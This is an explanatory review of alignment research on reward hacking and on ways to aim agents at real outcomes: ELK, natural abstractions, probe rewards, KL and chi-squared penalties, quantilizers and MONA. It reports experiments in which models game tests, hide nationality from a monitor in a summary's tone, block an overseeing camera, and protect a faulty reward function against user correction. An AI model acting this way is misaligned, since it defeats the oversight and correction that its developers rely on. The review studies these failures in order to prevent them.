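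Switching from example answers to RL also weakened the effect. In a model that did not write out its reasoning, the Charter documents raised Charter-following by 34% when the later training used examples, but by only 8% when it used RL. The reward was equally consistent with both motives, but after RL the models chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time, whatever documents they had seen. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

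They ran most versions of these experiments only once, the main task was simple, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used. Results from other studies conflict. Baines and colleagues report that Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that such effects tend to disappear when a model is later trained to reason, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects lasted.

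These results are compatible if a disposition learned from text survives later training that agrees with it but is fragile when that training contradicts it. Faulty rewards would then be more dangerous than you would expect from their number. When OpenAI's grader rewarded an agent for copying a software library it was supposed to recreate, the reward favoured getting the right result over doing honest work. A developer would have to keep such rewards very rare among the tasks where those two goals call for different actions, and most tasks may provide no evidence about which goal to favour.

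### Do models care about the world or about their inputs?

In 2026, a writer on LessWrong reassessed Yudkowsky's whole list in light of four years of progress. The writer first answered point 19, about aiming a system at particular things in the world, by citing a preference Claude had expressed in a conversation. A critic objected that nobody knows whether such a preference is about the world or only about the model's inputs, and that no publicly known training method gives good reason to expect that it is about the world.

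The writer withdrew the answer and admitted to having attacked a straw man. In the revised version, the writer compares point 19 to the complaint that language models aren't intelligent because they "just" predict the next word. The writer suggests that if an AI builds vast structures in space, it would be odd to keep asking whether it only cares about its sense data. But the writer concedes that the comparison isn't exact, because a powerful system might optimise a small difference between the world and its inputs until the difference became dangerous.

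Another participant went further, arguing that there is no reason to expect training to favour preferences about sense data over preferences about the world. Developers have made models less likely to delete a program's tests to get rid of a failure, which suggests to this participant that training can move a model's preferences towards what is really true. The participant acknowledged that current models' tendency to make their work look successful, which Greenblatt described, is evidence against this view, and was less sure about reward than about sense data.

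The two sides turned out to disagree about less than it first seemed. The critic leaned towards expecting a future superintelligence to care about things in the world, but insisted that nobody knows what current models care about or how to steer it reliably. The other participant accepted both claims and pointed out that the second is already in point 17. They still disagreed about whether aiming a system at the world is harder than aiming it at anything else.

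Pretraining gives some reason to doubt that a network will aim at its sense data rather than at the world. Human text is mostly about people and objects, and very little of it treats camera images or test results as ends in themselves. RL can push the network toward such ends whenever a grader rewards something that only looks right. The network's aim may therefore depend less on a general law about sense data than on how often appearances are misleading during training. Identical images still earn the same reward, but this doesn't determine which aim a pretrained network will form.

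Watching a model do useful work won't show whether it aims at an outcome in the world or only at receiving certain inputs, because the two aims lead to different behaviour only when the model believes it can achieve one without the other. Researchers could create such a belief. Baines and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained models on documents asserting particular facts to distinguish motives that otherwise produce the same behaviour. Suppose one copy of a model learns that an automatic checker catches a certain fault in a program, and another copy learns that neither the checker nor anyone else will ever notice it. If both repair the fault about 95% of the time, they seem to care whether the program works. If the second copy repairs it only 40% of the time, passing the check was a large part of the motive. Researchers would first have to confirm that each copy believed what it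 had read, and a good result for faulty programs might not apply to other things the model could fake.

### Does the amount of RL matter?

Turner has argued that developers won't produce a schemer just by scaling up pretraining and adding a little RL based on human feedback. When asked about training powerful AIs for a very long time on varied tasks, with rewards for outcomes, until they learned to pursue goals in many circumstances, he agreed that this "could be a very bad idea". He said that training for agency might well produce it, and that the resulting goals might be broad. He thought this kind of training was more dangerous than pretraining, but not that disaster would follow by default. Developers have since moved much closer to it.

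Light RL also helps with monitoring. Developers can train another copy of the pretrained model as a monitor, and if light RL teaches nothing new, the monitor should be about as capable as the model it monitors. After long RL, the model may have skills that the monitor lacks. One critic doubts that the monitor would be good enough even after light RL, since it can be easier to deceive than to detect deception.

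Supporters of pretraining reply that even long RL can reinforce only what the model actually tries, and a pretrained model mostly tries things that people might do. A computer with unlimited power, by contrast, could test every possible program and pick the one with the highest reward, however strange. Suppose a harmful strategy has three unusual steps, and the model takes each with a probability of one in a thousand. It will try the whole strategy about once in a billion attempts, so ten million attempts have only about a 1% chance of including it.

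This protection disappears if each step earns its own reward. The model will take the first step after about a thousand attempts, and training can then make that step common. The second and third can follow in the same way, so the model may learn the whole strategy within several thousand attempts. A good starting point therefore narrows the search less when small misdeeds are rewarded along the way than when the reward comes only at the end.

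Critics also point out that a search can be narrow enough to work and still produce surprises. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learns efficiently, but nobody can tell from its code which chess strategies it will use, only that it will tend to win. A defender of the narrowing argument accepts this and says the danger depends on how much room the training gives a system to explore, whether or not people call that training RL.

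The number of training steps is therefore only a rough guide to risk. In the experiment with the Charter, 164 examples overturned a preference learned from 190 million tokens of documents, without any RL. More RL gives a model more opportunities to find a faulty reward, but even a small amount can do harm if it consistently rewards the wrong thing.

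## Can an agent be aimed at a concept in its own model of the world?

A few misleading rewards can overturn a preference that an agent learned from text, so designers might prefer not to rely on rewards to select its aim. If the agent's model of the world already contains the concept of a diamond being in its vault, designers could try to connect its decisions directly to that concept. Succeeding would solve the pointing problem of how to make an agent optimise a chosen latent variable instead of the observations or reward that usually accompany it.

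### Scoring states of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent should score the states it infers, not the observations it receives. The agent computes its utility in two steps. From its history h of actions and observations, it first infers a model of its environment by choosing the program q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q). Here P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce this history, and ρ(q) is a prior probability that is higher for shorter programs. The agent then computes

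u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

where each z is a possible sequence of hidden states in the model. In other words, it works out how likely each version of events is, given everything it has done and seen, and averages the scores that its utility function gives them.

In the earlier vault example, an agent rewarded for the camera image prefers to fake the image once its fakes are good enough. Hibbard's agent scores each plan by the diamond's chance of survival, which is 0.9 if it guards the diamond and 0.1 if it fakes the image. Better fakes don't change these scores, because the agent's model predicts that a photograph in front of the lens won't stop a thief. The agent can also look away from the diamond without losing utility, since its model still places the diamond in the vault.

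This is consistent with the rule that identical images must earn identical rewards, because the agent also takes its own actions into account and scores a plan before carrying it out. If someone else swaps the diamond for a perfect copy and leaves no trace, Hibbard's agent won't notice either.

Hibbard's main example shows why such an agent has no reason to use a delusion box, which would let it control its own observations. The environment has three hidden variables, each true or false. They follow fixed rules, except that one takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent observes two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 at each step if its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both observations with any values.

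As long as the agent observes the real values, it can work out the third variable exactly. If it overwrites them, random errors build up in its estimates. After 70 steps it would be right about 72% of the time, and after 350 steps only about 51%, barely better than guessing. False readings don't help it match the hidden variable, so it doesn't use the delusion box.

Hibbard supports this with examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observations, so it has no reason to protect them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that some utility functions directly favour self-delusion even though they score states. For example, a function that gave a high score to the state in which the camera shows a diamond would bring back the original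 problem.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent that can't gain by faking its observations might still change the function that scores the states. Hibbard proves that, under some common assumptions, it would not choose to. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines which assumptions matter.

An ordinary RL agent maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ are the reward function's settings at that time. If the agent can change the later settings, it can raise its total by choosing ones that give higher rewards. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that instead maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), judging every future state by the settings at the current time, k. Changing the later settings doesn't by itself raise this agent's total, because it doesn't use them to judge its present plans.

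In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user can correct the mistake if the agent passes by, and the agent can change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. With two rocks and one diamond, three kinds of agent would score their options like this, counting only what ends up in the goal area:

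| What happens to the reward function | Ordinary RL agent | Uses current settings and plans for changes | Uses current settings and ignores changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent makes both rewards positive | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The user corrects it | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The ordinary agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything. An agent that plans for changes predicts that new settings would change its later behaviour, so it protects the faulty reward function and avoids the user. An agent that ignores changes assumes it will keep gathering rocks whatever happens, so it has no reason to prefer any of the three outcomes. In the example, it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. Like the indifferent agent in MIRI's shutdown problem, it lets people correct it but does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents.

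The result of Everitt and colleagues depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The second is that the agent maximises the objective its designers give it. According to premise 3, training on rewards does not reliably produce such an agent, so the result applies better to a program that plans explicitly than to a network whose aims are unknown.

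Everitt and colleagues follow Hibbard in making the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the state, to stop the agent from faking its observations. This works only if the reward function matches how the agent's model represents those beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is safe as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches models and the reward function stays the same, the agent will start trying to lose the diamond.

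### Finding the concept in a learned model

Designers can't know in advance which part of a learned model will represent what they care about. Hibbard suggests that they write a specification and have a program search the model for something that matches it. For example, if the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the program might use his name, address and photograph to find him in the model. It would then have to find the part that represents his health. It might find no match, or several.

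Hibbard assumes that a good matching program exists, and he expects the approach to work for agents that people build to act in the physical world. But in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he warns that future systems will learn models more complex than any in a human mind, which will make it hard to design safeguards into them.

Even a correct match may not last, because an agent whose goal refers to things in its model may replace that model with a better one in which the goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent at first represents the diamond as a single object, but later represents everything in the vault as atoms. The new model has no variable for the diamond. The agent could define the diamond as those particular atoms, or as any crystal with the same structure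 and shape. Both definitions fit everything that has happened so far, but a plan to sell the original and replace it with a synthetic copy would keep the diamond in the vault only under the second.

De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving such crises. Freezing the agent's model of the world would avoid them, but the agent would then stop learning. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent may have a reason to freeze its own model if it plans for changes to its objective and its reward depends on its beliefs, because a new model could change what it later pursues.

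### A planner that finds the errors

Designers could instead use examples to teach the agent which states are good, and update this learned value function as the agent's model improves. Some alignment researchers find this encouraging. If the same kind of network learns both the model and the values, they expect the values to carry over to new situations about as well as the agent's abilities do, contrary to Yudkowsky's point 21. People could also correct the agent's misunderstandings by giving it more examples once it is in use.

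But a planner may pick a plan that the value function badly overrates, and, as in the railway example, stronger optimisation makes this more likely. Suppose the function gives one plan in 100,000 a far higher score than it deserves. An agent that compares 100 plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan, while an agent that compares a million is almost certain to encounter one and will then choose it.

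The optimists reply that an agent whose planner exploits errors in its value function will act incoherently, because its plans will fit noise rather than serve a consistent rival goal. If so, the quality of the value function limits how effectively the agent can pursue anything. That would make a competent takeover less likely, but a powerful agent could still do great harm with a single bad plan.

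### The concepts that people's values refer to

People's values may also refer to things that have no counterpart in the agent's model, however good that model is. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth observes that people care about things like trees, cars and the happiness of others, which are latent variables in their own models of the world, inferred from what they see and hear. The problem is to find what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in an AI's model, and to turn that into an objective for the AI.

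In one of his examples, an AI asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person gives a low rank to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but overlooks killings that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news. The AI could instead try to optimise the things people value, rather than their estimates of those things, but some of those things may not exist. For example, someone may value the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, no real state of affairs satisfies that value.

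An AI that evaluates plans with the person's model will therefore inherit that model's mistakes, while an AI that uses only its own model may have no variable for what the person values. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid this, because they can't predict all the effects of those actions. Some actions may not fit their model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted premodern thinkers' ideas.

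Observing people's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. People choose based on what they expect to happen, so their choices show nothing about how they value things those choices can't affect, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never meet. Wentworth considers the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment, and thinks it would remain difficult even if values were simple.

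One reply is that the AI should use people's beliefs as well as their values. If people have good reason to trust the AI's model, their own way of weighing evidence will lead the AI to rely on that model too. If they lack good reason to trust it, they shouldn't want the AI to act on it. People have also often found out that something they valued doesn't exist, and an AI could learn how they would want to deal with such cases. The AI would then need to learn how people think beliefs and values should change, as well as their current values.

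### Asking a model what it knows

The pointers problem is easier when the concept is as ordinary as a diamond and the AI probably knows where the diamond is. The remaining task is to get the AI to report what it knows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge and made it the subject of its first technical report, in December 2021.

ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A network called the predictor forecasts what the cameras will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. To do this well, it probably has to represent what happens to the diamond. Using cases where people are confident they know the answer, developers then train a reporter to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. If the reporter also gave true answers in all other cases,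 developers could base the reward on those answers instead of the camera images.

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer. The other answers with whatever a person watching the cameras would believe. The two agree whenever the person is right, so they agree on all the training cases if people label them correctly. But if the diamond is gone and the AI has put a photograph of it in front of the lens, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the second answers that it is safe.

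Mistaken labels make this worse. If people label 10,000 cases and get 20 of them wrong, a perfect translator matches 99.8% of the labels, while a perfect simulator matches all of them. More labels of the same kind would favor the simulator even more.

ARC looked for a training method that would produce the translator even in the worst case, but didn't find one. For example, developers could favour simpler reporters, on the grounds that simulating a person is complicated. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from how people do, translating its knowledge may be more complicated than simulating a person. This shows that the method could fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

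### Do different learners share concepts?

Translation would be easier if an AI's concepts closely matched human ones. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. It holds that the structure of the world leads many different learners to the same high-level concepts. Examining one tree reveals a lot about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would find the concept of a tree useful. Similarly, a gas contains a vast number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict most of its effect on things far away.

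If the hypothesis is true, researchers could work out which variables summarise the information that distant parts of a system carry about each other, then look for the same variables inside a trained network. A match would let them refer to the diamond without understanding the rest of the model.

Some evidence suggests that language models have concepts people can recognise. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that read a model's beliefs about its user, or the harmfulness of a request, from its internal activity. But this is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because these models learned from human text. A better test would use agents that had learned mainly from their own experience.

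The best counterexamples are concepts that depend on human interests or mistakes, such as ghosts. The AI's concept may also match a person's only in part. A person's concept of a fusion power generator may include safety precautions, while the AI's includes only what makes fusion efficient, so a design that fits the AI's concept perfectly could be deadly. Even when the match is exact, "the diamond" and "what the camera shows" may both be natural concepts, so we can't infer from the hypothesis which one the agent pursues.

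### Redirecting a search

Wentworth has also proposed a way to make an agent pursue a concept once researchers have found it in the network. He expects capable networks to develop a general search process that takes a goal as input and looks for plans to achieve it. Researchers would locate this process and make the concept its goal. They would not need a reward that leads training to the right aim, so the method would bypass premises 2 and 3 if it worked.

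This works only if the network keeps its goal separate from its planning and researchers can recognise both. A network made up of many special-purpose habits, like the kludge in the behavioural selection model, may have no single goal to replace. Even in the CoinRun agent, different parts had learned different targets.

A network that does contain a general search may use it for many purposes during a single task. An agent fetching a diamond, for example, may search for a key, then for a route to the door. If researchers overwrite the goal of finding the key, the agent's overall aim stays the same. If they do replace the overall aim, the agent will direct all of its planning ability at their version of the concept, including any errors in it.

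### Attaching value to a concept

Byrnes has proposed something similar for model-based RL agents that learn roughly as a human brain does within a lifetime. Besides its model of the world, such an agent has a critic that judges how good each thought or plan is. His plan, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, is to change the connections between a chosen concept and the critic so that the critic approves of the concept.

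*we have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes the procedure. Developers get the agent to think about the concept, perhaps by asking it to, and record which representations become active. They then set the weights from those representations to the critic so that the critic assigns them a high value. The essay presents this as one of the two most specific and practical alignment plans its author has found.

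Even if developers make an agent value human flourishing, its other desires can change which plan it chooses. Suppose, as a simplification, that the critic scores a plan by multiplying the strength of each active concept by its weight and adding up the results. Developers give "human flourishing" a weight of 10, but earlier training has left a weight of 3 on "more computing power". A plan that activates flourishing at 0.6 and computing power at 0 scores 6. A plan that activates flourishing at 0.5 and computing power at 1 scores 8, so the agent chooses it. The developers would have to find and remove such competing desires, or make the desire for flourishing strong enough to outweigh them.

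Increasing the weight doesn't help if the concept responds to the wrong things. A plan to fill the world with smiling faces might activate "human flourishing" at 0.95, more strongly than any plan that would help people. Later learning could also change what the concept represents, as in de Blanc's crises.

Byrnes doesn't claim to have answered these objections. He writes that he has no strong reason to believe the plan would fail, but also no robust reason to believe it would work. His standard of success is a future much better than the present, not the best possible one. At the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, he still listed the plan as one of two "sketchy plans" for alignment. There he suggests giving an agent more modest desires than human flourishing, such as obeying people, following the law and inventing a better solar cell.

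### Using a network's internal activity as a reward

Researchers have begun to test part of this idea on language models. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims. They computed the rewards from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the same model.

They started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with access to web search, marked which of Gemma's claims were false. The researchers then trained probes, small networks that take another network's internal activity as input, to predict these judgments. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. The frozen copy then processed Gemma's response, and other probes used the copy's internal activity to estimate the probability that the response had dealt with the error. The reward combined this estimate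 with a check that the response was readable and relevant.

After 360 training steps, and with the probes choosing among 32 versions of each correction, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 came from the corrections themselves fixing false claims. With the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims than it did without them, so much of the benefit didn't depend on RL.

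The probes also missed about 44 of every 100 false claims. Of the roughly 56 they caught, the model corrected about 12, withdrew about 20, and handled about 24 badly.

The most encouraging result is that the untrained model's internal activity contained information about the quality of its corrections that its written ratings lacked. Prasad and colleagues had the model write 256 versions of each correction, then chose among them using either the probes or the model's own written ratings. Choosing with the probes succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often. Computing the method's rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

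But the probes learned to predict Gemini's judgments, which puts them in the same position as ARC's reporter. If Gemini makes a systematic mistake, a probe that predicts the mistake fits the training data better than one that tracks the truth. Prasad and colleagues argue that their probes, unlike a large reward model, are too simple to learn many different rules from limited data. A simple probe can't simulate a grader, but it wouldn't have to if the language model already represented what a grader would believe. Gemini also graded the final results, so errors it made in both the training labels and the grading would not show up in the scores, although the researchers checked some of the judgments by hand.

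Other methods use no outside judgments. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions Reinforcement Learning from Internal Feedback, a framework in which a model learns only from signals it produces itself. Such signals are unlikely to correct a model that is confidently wrong, because nothing in the training contradicts it.

A model trained to satisfy a probe might also learn to fool it. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by reading the frozen copy, whose internal activity the trained model can't directly change. The trained model can still learn to write text that misleads the copy, just as a policy can learn to exploit a reward model. They found no sign of the simplest kinds of cheating. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), and in a blind comparison Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. They conclude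 that accuracy was easier to learn than evasion of the probes in this experiment, but they think it plausible that further optimisation would change that.

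## Can training be designed to avoid these problems?

Designers who can't make a reward impossible to exploit could change the training instead. They could make the agent optimise less hard, plan less far ahead or remain unsure of its goal, or they could build a system that isn't an agent.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The most common way to limit optimisation is to penalise the new policy π for departing from a trusted policy π₀, which for a chatbot is usually the model as it was before RL. Training then maximises

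E[R] − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

Here R is the proxy reward, the sum is over every possible answer x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the divergence Gao and colleagues used to measure how far a policy had moved. The best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(x)e^(R(x)/β).

Suppose the trusted policy gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, an excellent one 10% of the time and a deceptive one 0.1% of the time. The proxy rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 3, but their true values are 0, 1 and −5. The trusted policy's answers have an average true value of 0.095. With β = 1, excellent answers rise to 23% and deceptive ones to 1.7%, and the average true value rises to 0.14. With β = 0.25, 96% of the answers are deceptive and the average falls to −4.8.

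The penalty is meant to limit the damage from the faulty rewards described in premises 1 and 2, without correcting them. Designers have to choose β without seeing the true values, and a stronger penalty also rules out policies that would be much better than the trusted one.

Even a strong penalty can fail if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward at almost no penalty while being no more useful than the trusted policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

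For example, suppose the trusted policy's average reward is 0, but it has a one in a million chance of giving an answer that mistakenly earns 1,000. A new policy that gives this answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Suppose another answer mistakenly earns a million and has a one in a trillion chance of being given. A policy that gives it once in 100,000 tries also raises the average by 10, at a divergence of only 0.00015. In both cases the policy is almost unchanged, so people gain nothing from the higher reward.

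This doesn't work if large errors become rare fast enough. If the answer that earns 1,000 had a probability of e^(−1000), giving it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 10, and using a more extreme answer to gain the same average reward would not reduce the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can raise the true quality of answers without limit if errors are light-tailed in this way, errors are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They admit that the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

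They also sampled the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for text that the larger model overrated. A system that used the best example 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only about 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these two models. A reward with an upper limit, such as a pass-or-fail score, prevents it, but the example with deceptive answers shows that a bounded reward can still do harm.

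### When the trusted policy is an imitation

Developers who keep an RL agent close to a reference policy often use one that predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this does not keep the agent close to what people would actually do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out everything that people would never do, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. An RL agent can then find the simple behaviour that earns the most reward, even if people would never do it.

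Their proof uses an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs a higher probability. Suppose the rule "after this event, maximise reward" adds 20 bits to a program that describes an ordinary person. If the event has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well, so the imitator gives the longer one about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the shorter one's probability. The agent can then adopt the rule with a total divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, no matter how long it follows the rule.

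More data about people barely helps, because the agent only has to wait for a simple event that hasn't happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows over time more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was close to the state of the art. The RL agent played a teacher, and its reward was how positive another model rated a student's replies. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. The agent used most of its budget at the start to switch to silence, and staying silent then used almost none.

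A budget of 10 produced the same habit less reliably. That budget allows behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000 under the original model, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the larger-budget agent's 89% of the time. The argument also requires that the best ways to earn reward are usually simple, which the experiment did not test.

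Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the trusted person, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0, the imitator gives it 0, so an agent limited to a finite penalty for departing from the imitator could never take it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator is at least as safe as staying close to the person. But nobody can compute the imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They also expect the method to prevent some of the best superhuman performance, and it would need people available to help.

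### A better penalty

The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but small changes in actions can add up. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the trusted policy's actions while the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, which they call the occupancy measure μ. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, and maximise

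J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(μ_π‖μ₀), where λ = σ√(1 − r²).

J(π, R̃) is the policy's expected proxy reward. The proxy has standard deviation σ and correlation r with the true reward, both measured on the trusted policy's behaviour. The closer r is to 1, the weaker the penalty needs to be.

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster when a policy does something the trusted policy almost never does. In the heavy-tailed example, raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100. Raising the other answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also gives about 100, so moving to the rarer error no longer reduces the penalty.

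Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings, three of them from Pan and colleagues' experiments. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better), with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
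|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

Either penalty prevents most of the damage. The new one helps a great deal with insulin, where the usual penalty does not improve on the trusted policy. For the chatbot, the two penalties differ by less than the variation between training runs. A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states to reach, so comparing occupancy is the same as comparing actions. The distinction should matter more for language models that work as agents over many steps.

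These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer who can't see the true reward would have trouble finding. However, the chi-squared penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Measured in standard deviations, the guaranteed improvement over the trusted policy is at least

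r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²),

where g is the gain in proxy reward. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 2, this is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the policy gets the same gain by moving further away, to χ² = 5, the bound falls to −0.4, and the policy may be worse than the one it started from. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in all five of their environments.

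Both guarantees exclude anything the trusted policy never does, because the correlation provides no information about it. This severely restricts an agent that is supposed to find plans nobody has thought of. Designers also have to know the correlation, or at least not overestimate it.

Cross and colleagues recommend a quantilizer as another way to limit optimisation. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose a trusted policy has a one in a million chance of choosing a disastrous action. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of that policy's choices raises the chance at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, even if the disastrous action scores highest on the proxy. But over a thousand such decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could reach about 10%.

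### Limiting foresight

An agent that tampers with the evidence for its reward usually needs at least two steps, one to set up the trick and another to benefit from it. Byrnes objected that rewarding only short-term progress would prevent such schemes but would also give up long-term planning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes keeping some of that planning by having an overseer do it. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

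Ordinary RL reinforces an action according to its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA instead uses the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its actual consequences. An action that sets up a later trick earns nothing from the trick's success, so training generally won't reinforce it unless the overseer approves of it in advance. This addresses premise 2 directly. It also addresses part of premise 4, because the overseer doesn't have to detect the scheme.

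Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings:

- **Programming.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nothing checked whether they were thorough. With ordinary RL, it learned to write trivial tests that a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on hidden tests of good quality.
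- **Loans.** The same model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers made the data biased, so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never objected. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.
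- **Boxes.** In a simple grid, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box, but an agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone.

The overseer's foresight did not have to be perfect. In the grid, adding noise to the approval score made the MONA agent less reliable at its task, but even with a lot of noise there was some planning horizon at which the agent did well without cheating.

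Basing the approval score on real consequences brought the problem back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and checking its decision. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because doing so now raised the approval score immediately.

MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that looks up the expected answers to the tests. The model also has a reason to make each action look good to the overseer, as in Lang and colleagues' examples. Designers can make each step small enough to judge, but then the overseer has to do more of the planning. And under premise 3, a model may pursue long-term goals learned elsewhere, perhaps from pretraining, even though its RL does not reward them.

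MONA can make a system much less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for them. They intended MONA for later systems whose plans people could no longer judge.

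### Uncertainty about the goal

A designer could also build an agent that allows for the possibility that its reward is wrong. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a robot try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot treats the person's behaviour as evidence about the reward. This design answers premise 1 because the robot never treats a written reward as final.

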